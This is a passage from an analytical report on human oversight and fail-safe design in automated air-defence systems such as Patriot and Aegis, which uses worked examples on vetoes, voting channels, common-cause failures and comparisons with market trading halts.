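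Most of the evidence in their report comes from accidents in other fields. US regulators investigating Tesla's driver assistance found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. The driver in the first fatal US crash was watching a film and ignored several alerts. Another study they cite found that drivers who started with a more capable system carried their trust over to less capable ones. The Army may similarly have carried its confidence from fighting Iraqi missiles in 1991 into 2003, when the skies were full of friendly aircraft.

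The 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 illustrates the loss of skill. Ice disrupted the aircraft's speed measurements and the autopilot shut off. The crew then stalled the aircraft and, amid confusing alarms, failed to recognise the stall. Automation had made flying safer overall, but it had also given pilots less practice at flying without it.

Such cases show that even trained people can trust a machine too much. They cannot show how often this happens, because cases in which someone noticed the problem in time are rarely written up. Too much trust in machines also does not explain every failure. The crew of the Vincennes had accurate data in front of them but believed one another instead.

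### Army and Navy practice

Patriot and Aegis have much the same automatic functions, but the Army and the Navy trained their crews to use them differently, so Kahn and colleagues compare the two services.

The Army preferred the automatic mode, in which the machine's classification normally stood. The Navy assigns several qualified sailors to identify a track, even when the system could do it alone, and teaches them that the equipment fails. A 1991 Navy training manual warns that IFF may not be working and tells crews to send friendly aircraft to look at a doubtful contact. But it says that if time is short and there is no correct reply, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy".

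That last instruction undoes some of the earlier caution, because a crew may know that IFF is unreliable and still be under orders to treat a missing reply as hostile. Training crews to doubt IFF then helps only when they have time to act on the doubt.

Kahn and colleagues write that in 1988 Aegis identified the airliner as civilian and the crew overlooked this. Crowe's review contradicts them, stating that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type and that people still had to judge this. The crew did overlook an accurate altitude and a civil code, but neither proved that the aircraft was harmless.

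The comparison doesn't establish which service has the safer practice. Both services have shot down aircraft they should have protected. The Army's batteries were also guarding against ballistic missiles, which leave less time to react than most of the threats a ship faces, so the difference in method is partly due to the task.

### When a veto does more good than harm

A supervisor can stop a wrong shot, but can also stop a right one or delay it until it is too late. Let c be the share of wrong shots that the supervisor stops and b the share of right shots that the supervisor blocks. With the harms from the threshold calculation, F for a false engagement and M for a missed one, the supervisor reduces total harm when

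c × wrong shots × F > b × right shots × M

In an invented example, a ship's defence system proposes 100 shots, 90 at missiles and ten at friendly jets, and every shot would hit. The supervisor blocks 60 per cent of the shots at jets and 5 per cent of the shots at missiles, which saves six jets but lets 4.5 missiles through. If the loss is 100 for each jet shot down (F) and 300 for each missile let through (M), the supervisor prevents a loss of 600 but causes a loss of 1,350, so the ship would be better off without the veto.

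If half of the proposed shots were wrong, the same supervisor would prevent a loss of 3,000 and cause a loss of 750. With these numbers, the veto is worth having when more than one in five proposed shots is wrong. If the track might be an airliner, with F = 1,000, the veto is worth having when more than about one in 40 is wrong.

So the same person can make a defence safer near a busy air route and more dangerous during a mass missile attack. Better training, or evidence that the machine lacks, would raise c, and extra time would help to lower b. The Patriot crews in 2003 had little of any of these, so it is unsurprising that giving them nominal control achieved so little.

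No one has published values of c and b for a real air-defence crew, so there is little numerical evidence either that a human veto makes these weapons safe or that it has no practical effect.

### The shots that nobody investigates

Accidents are a poor way to estimate those figures because successes are less well documented. A navy holds an inquiry when a ship shoots down an airliner or a friendly jet, but when an operator sees that a track is wrong and cancels the engagement, the only record may be a line in a log. Correct automatic shots are usually reported publicly only as part of a total, if at all.

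Gettysburg's two shots at friendly jets were a very small share of the fighting. Houthi forces had tried to attack Navy ships more than 200 times by the time of the shootdown, according to Air Force Times. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that the carrier groups shot down hundreds of drones and missiles. In Iraq in 2003, the U.S. Army Research Laboratory calculated, friendly aircraft accounted for two of Patriot's 11 engagements, or 18 per cent.

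The Navy's greater reliance on people may not explain the difference, because many of the targets in the Red Sea were slow drones, which gave crews longer to identify them. The public totals also do not separate human decisions from automatic ones, and a sample of 11 with two errors is too small to give a reliable rate. The count of errors is incomplete as well, since the third aircraft that Gettysburg targeted became public only because investigators were looking into the other two.

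A fairer test would compare the crew and the automatic mode on the same tracks, as engineers compared TCAS and ACAS X on the same encounters. Ships already record much of the data this would need. Investigators used the tapes from Vincennes to reconstruct what each console showed and which buttons the operators pressed. A navy could replay such recordings from ordinary patrols as well as accidents, work out what the automatic mode would have done with each track, and count how often the crew's decision was better.

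## Whether a fast weapon system can be made failsafe

Crews do not always catch a wrong shot in time, so designers also have to plan for errors that both the software and its operator miss. Most dangerous machinery is designed to stop when something goes wrong. But a missile defence that stops during an attack leaves its ship exposed, and one that keeps firing with a fault may kill a friendly crew.

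### Machines with a safe state

A nuclear reactor has a safe state that regulators have defined in detail. When sensors detect trouble, the protection system drops neutron-absorbing rods into the core and stops the chain reaction within seconds. US rules treat the ability to shut a reactor down and "maintain it in a safe shutdown condition" as a basic safety function, according to the online federal code (eCFR). They also require two independent ways of controlling the reaction that work on different principles. *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance for its reviewers of digital control systems, quotes that requirement.

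Even this safe state needs working equipment, because just after shutdown the fuel still gives off about 6 per cent of the heat it produces at full power. At Fukushima in 2011, the running reactors shut down automatically after the earthquake, but the tsunami then disabled their cooling and three of them melted down. But the main loss from an unnecessary shutdown is electricity, so designers can let the protection system shut the reactor down on weak evidence.

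Runtime assurance, as Singletary and colleagues use it, also needs a safe state where the backup manoeuvre can end. Whether switching off a ship's missile defence is safe depends on how likely a missile is to arrive while it is off. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the system needs one minute to restart after a fault. If missiles arrive once every ten days on average, the chance that one arrives in that minute is about one in 14,400. In a raid with a missile every two minutes on average, the chance is 39 per cent. Switching the weapon off after every fault is therefore a reasonable default in peacetime, but it can leave the ship undefended during an attack.

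People have already died when defenders held fire. On 28 January 2024, an attack drone hit Tower 22, a US base in Jordan, killing three soldiers and wounding more than 40. According to Gopalaswamy and Dant, it arrived as an American drone was returning, and nobody fired an interceptor. *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly* (Baldor and Madhani, 2024) cited preliminary reports that the defenders may have mistaken it for the returning drone.

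### What the usual safeguards leave uncovered

Restricting automatic fire to one sector limits the damage from any fault. Suppose a fault makes the system fire at everything for an hour, during which 20 friendly aircraft pass. If only two cross the permitted sector, the restriction protects the other 18. It does not protect those two, or the ship if a missile comes from another direction. Reserving a corridor for returning aircraft creates a different risk, because an enemy can fly along it. The attack on Tower 22 shows how dangerous that can be, whether or not the attackers timed the drone's arrival deliberately.

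Restricting the class of target protects friendly aircraft only while the software classifies tracks correctly, which Patriot's failed to do in Iraq.

A limit on the number of rounds a system can fire caps the harm from one malfunction. On USS Gettysburg, a rule that allowed only one shot before a new check might have protected the second jet's crew, but not the first jet's. But such a limit can also lead to the loss of the ship. In the earlier example of four interceptors and two missiles, firing in pairs and checking in between gave a 71 per cent chance of destroying both missiles. If the system may fire only two interceptors before a person renews its permission, and the renewal comes too late, the chance falls to 28 per cent. An enemy could also use cheap drones to exhaust the allowance before sending missiles.

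Reversion to manual control requires a person to take over just when the machine faces a situation it cannot handle, and the crew may have only the same faulty data and a few seconds to study it. Identification errors also happen away from ships and their automatic modes. Phillips (2026) reports in *Air Force F-16 downed by US aircraft* that a US F-16 went down in the Middle East in December 2026 because of "incorrect targeting" by another US aircraft.

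Aborting an interceptor in flight works only if someone discovers the mistake before the interceptor reaches its target. An interceptor averaging 1,200 m/s takes about 41 seconds to meet a friendly jet that is 60 km away and approaching at 250 m/s. If the jet is 15 km away, it takes about ten seconds. In that time, a person has to notice the error, convince whoever controls the missile, and get the command through. The delay of almost five minutes on the night of the Gettysburg shootdown was far too long.

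The evidence that an abort saved the second jet is poor, and the missile may simply have missed. The Washington Times (2025) reports that it "deactivated before impact", but in Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the aircrew say that its motor burned out and it passed one or two plane-lengths behind them.

The jets' crews were the first to know that Gettysburg's shots were wrong, because they saw the missiles turn towards them. Designers could let a valid friendly signal from the target stop an interceptor automatically, so that no time is lost to discussion. But this safeguard would fail if the aircraft's transponder or the ship's receiver was broken, and an enemy who copied the signal could stop every interceptor fired at him.

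### Three channels that vote

Designers can also use several identification channels, each with its own sensor and software, and fire only when enough of them agree. Suppose there are three channels, each is wrong 1 per cent of the time, and the system follows any two that agree. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong together is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.0298%

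Unlike raising the firing threshold, majority voting reduces both kinds of error. If each of three channels wrongly calls 1 per cent of friends hostile and 1 per cent of missiles friendly, the vote cuts both rates to about 0.03 per cent, or one error in 3,400 decisions. Requiring all three channels to agree before firing cuts false engagements to one in a million, but the system then misses about 3 per cent of missiles.

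The calculation assumes that the channels fail independently. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, teaching material on reliability, warn that failures with a shared cause can defeat redundancy. Suppose a tenth of each channel's errors come from a cause that affects all three channels at once. Every channel is then wrong in 0.1 per cent of decisions, and the vote passes the error through. Independent errors add about 0.02 per cent, bringing the total to 0.12 per cent, four times the original figure.

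| Channels that must agree | All errors independent | A tenth of errors shared by all |
|---|---|---|
| A single channel | 1% | 1% |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 0.12% |
| Three of five | 0.001% | 0.10% |

Adding two more channels improves the figure in the middle column 30 times but hardly changes the one in the last column. With only three channels, cutting the shared part from a tenth to a hundredth would bring the total down to 0.04 per cent. Money is therefore better spent on making the channels different than on adding more of them.

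Voting also needs a rule for missing channels. If jamming blocks one of the three and the other two must still agree, the system will fail to fire at about 2 per cent of missiles. If either one is enough to trigger firing, it will fire at about 2 per cent of friends.

### The same fault on every ship

After the Gettysburg shootdown, the Navy found that a software fault in how IFF worked with other systems was not limited to cruisers. According to TWZ, an officer told reporters that it existed "across the board". By then, more than 30 US warships had taken part in sustained combat. The Navy has since spent over $55 million correcting deficiencies in the Aegis weapon system.

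A captain who doubts a track may ask a nearby ship for a second opinion. If both ships run the same faulty software, their agreement is weak evidence that the track is correct. In the voting example, three copies of one program could share nearly all their errors instead of a tenth of them, and the vote would then be wrong almost 1 per cent of the time. When ships run identical software, a correction developed for one can repair all of them, but the Navy has to discover the fault first, and here it began searching only after a jet was lost.

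Nuclear regulators have worried for decades that redundant systems can fail together. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission warns that this can happen when the systems run identical software with a design defect that testing never revealed. Such a defect can stop a safety function from working or activate it when it isn't needed. In a weapon, it could prevent the system from engaging a real threat or cause it to fire when there is none. The commission's rules call for redundant channels that differ in design and operating principle, as far as is practical.

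A ship could combine radar with an infrared camera, a receiver that detects a missile's own radar, and a list of expected flights. These would be unlikely to share a software bug, but their errors might still not be independent, because one event outside the ship could mislead several of them. For example, a friendly jet that returns early, fast and low with a dead transponder would look suspicious on radar, would not answer the ship's identification query, and would not be on the list of expected flights.

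Gopalaswamy and Dant similarly argue that no single company should own the software linking Golden Dome's sensors to its weapons, because that would create a single point of failure and give the company leverage over the government. They want an open interface and a neutral integrator. An open interface allows different programs to be installed side by side, but somebody would still have to pay for more than one.

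### When fast systems react to each other

The faults described so far each arose inside one defence system. Fast systems can also do harm when they all work as designed but react to one another. The best-documented case is the "flash crash" on the US stock market on 6 May 2010. The blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reproduces the summary of an investigation by the staffs of the two market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC.

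At 2:32 p.m., when investors were already nervous, an investment fund started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its rule was to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts, then began reselling them, largely to one another. That raised the volume, so the program sold faster. If volume doubles from 10,000 contracts a minute to 20,000, such a program doubles its sales from 900 to 1,800, even if no new buyer has appeared.

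In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, the high-frequency traders exchanged over 27,000 contracts while buying only about 200 more than they sold. The price had fallen by more than 5 per cent in four and a half minutes. At 2:45:28 the exchange's computer paused trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose, although the fund's program kept selling for another six minutes.

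Varma (2010), in *Flash crash report is superficial and disappointing*, found few convincing explanations in the inquiry's account of the cause. But the pause and the recovery that followed are on record, regardless of which trader did most to start the fall.

Individual shares fared worse after the pause because many trading firms had programmed their systems to stop when prices moved too far. Each stop was sensible for the firm that used it, but together they removed so many buyers that some shares traded at a penny. Some firms went back to manual trading, but people could follow only a few shares because volume had risen nearly tenfold. The regulators concluded that one firm's withdrawal may do little harm while many at once can cause a crisis, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Ships that protect one another could have the same problem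 if jamming makes each ship's defence shut down to be safe, because the whole group would lose its protection at the same moment.

### Trading halts after 2010

In *Recommendations Regarding Regulation of Trading in Equity Securities* (2011), the Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee judged that the five-second pause had worked well. But it doubted that five seconds would be enough if real news was driving prices down, because trading might then halt repeatedly with only computers responding.

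Regulators had by then introduced a five-minute pause for any large company's shares if the price moved 10 per cent within five minutes. A single mistaken trade could trigger the pause, and trading stayed closed even if buyers came back at once. The exchanges then proposed a replacement, according to a notice on govinfo, the US government's publications site. Under the replacement, trading can continue within a band of permitted prices. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes and then reopens with an auction, as Moise (2023) explains.

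Trading halts have had mixed results. On 24 August 2015, 327 exchange-traded products were halted a total of 1,278 times, and an SEC study found that trading rules and opening procedures had worsened the turmoil, according to The TRADE's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility*.

Halts covering the whole market did better in March 2020, when on four days the S&P 500 fell 7 per cent and trading stopped for 15 minutes. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker ("MWCB") Working Group* (2021) concluded that the halts appeared to calm the market without causing harm, though the exchanges wrote it about their own mechanism, with advice from large trading firms. A halt gives people time to think, but prices can still fall afterwards. On 16 March the index crossed the threshold one second after the market opened, and it ended the day down 12 per cent.

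Two of the working group's recommendations would also suit a weapon. The halts depend on a single index, so the group wanted a separate organisation to calculate it independently as a backup. It also wanted important trading firms to rehearse a halt at least once a year.

### Is there a halt between enemies?

A trading halt works because every order passes through an exchange that can refuse it. All the traders stop together, so nobody gains much by continuing, and everyone knows the rule beforehand. The exchanges could also undo some of the damage, which is not possible after a missile hit. After the flash crash, they cancelled more than 20,000 trades whose prices were at least 60 per cent away from those shortly before.

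Two hostile navies have no shared authority that can halt both sides, as a stock exchange can halt trading. If one ship paused, the other side's missiles would keep coming. Governments have hotlines, and the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 that their ships would not simulate attacks on each other. Such arrangements can prevent a first shot or end a fight after hours, but a telephone call is too slow to interrupt a fight that lasts a minute.

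One side can keep a mistaken launch from escalating by limiting its own automatic response. Suppose each side automatically launches two missiles for every one it detects, and each reply takes ten seconds. A single mistaken launch leads to 2, then 4, then 8, and after a minute the latest round has 64. If one side instead lets its system reply to only one launch in five, with a single missile, and leaves the rest to people, each launch by the other side leads, on average, to 0.2 in reply and 0.4 in return. Each round is then smaller on average than the last, and a mistaken launch by the other side leads to an automatic exchange averaging two launches, including the first. In general, an exchange dies out if the product of the two sides' average replies per launch is less than one.

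The most practical limit of this kind is to let the machine shoot only at missiles already in flight, not at the ship or battery that launched them. Destroying an incoming missile gives the other side little reason to retaliate. The limit would fail if the other side saw the interceptors on radar and mistook them for an attack. It also leaves the enemy's launchers intact, so a commander who expects a long battle may not want to keep to it.

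Distance can also give people time to act. If two fleets stay 200 km apart, a missile travelling at 850 m/s takes nearly four minutes to cross the gap. That is long enough for a person to check a second source of evidence, provided that something other than the ship's own mast radar detects the missile early.

Something closer to a real trading halt is possible within one force, where everyone accepts the same authority. If an aircraft or ship reported that friendly forces were firing on it, the network could automatically block further shots at that track until a person reviewed it, while the rest of the defence carried on. This would need a dependable network, which Gettysburg did not have.

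### A stated rate of harm

Some engineers would say that "failsafe" is the wrong standard for such a weapon, because no state of it is harmless during an attack. A navy could instead set limits on how often its defence may fire wrongly and how much harm one malfunction may do, then design and test the system to meet them. Reactor rules already allow something similar, since they require that a protection system keep working under accident conditions or be "acceptable on some other defined basis".

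The best argument for stating a maximum rate of false engagements, instead of calling a system failsafe, is honesty. A commander who is told that a system is failsafe may use it near an air route without considering the risk, but could estimate that risk if told that the system may fire wrongly once in 10,000 hours of automatic operation. If 30 ships each use the automatic mode for 100 hours a year, the fleet should expect up to one false engagement about every three years. If each ship's software also stops for a check after two shots, one such incident can involve no more than two interceptors. Legislators and airlines could debate these figures, and the navy could withdraw the system if its record turned out worse. A second limit, on incoming missiles that the system fails to stop, would keep the navy from meeting the standard by never firing.

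Critics can reply that nobody would know whether the stated rate was true. By the rule of three used in the testing calculation, the fleet would need 30,000 hours without a false engagement to support that limit with 95 per cent confidence, which would take ten years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission says the likelihood of shared software failures "cannot be predicted through traditional design analysis methods", though it has since allowed plants to use risk estimates in deciding how much protection they need. But reactor operators do not face an enemy who is trying to cause the failure.

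An average rate of false engagements can also hide whether they are spread out or happen all at once. The limit in the example would allow thirty false engagements spread over a century. It would also allow a hidden fault that did nothing for a century and then made all 30 ships fire at friendly aircraft on the same night. The navy could survive the first case, but the second might ground its own air force in the middle of a war. The rate also doesn't measure how serious each error is, and firing at a single aircraft from a neighbouring country that already feared an attack could start a conflict.

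An official limit on false engagements also raises moral objections. The airliner passengers who bear part of the risk never agreed to it, and people can come to treat the limit as an allowance. Once one false engagement every three years counts as acceptable performance, an investigator may have less reason to ask why a particular crew died.

These objections apply most strongly to the estimated error rate and much less to the limit on the harm from each incident. Engineers can test a mechanical stop on a gun's arc, or a counter that blocks the third interceptor, in an afternoon. They could assess such limits with the regulator's method for shared failures, which is to assume that the failure has happened and judge whether the result would be acceptable. For a ship, that would mean assuming that every identification channel is wrong for ten minutes, then counting the friendly and civilian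 aircraft that its sector, range and ammunition limits would still allow it to hit. If the count includes a full airliner, the commander has a reason to narrow those limits or keep the automatic mode off, however low the estimated error rate is.
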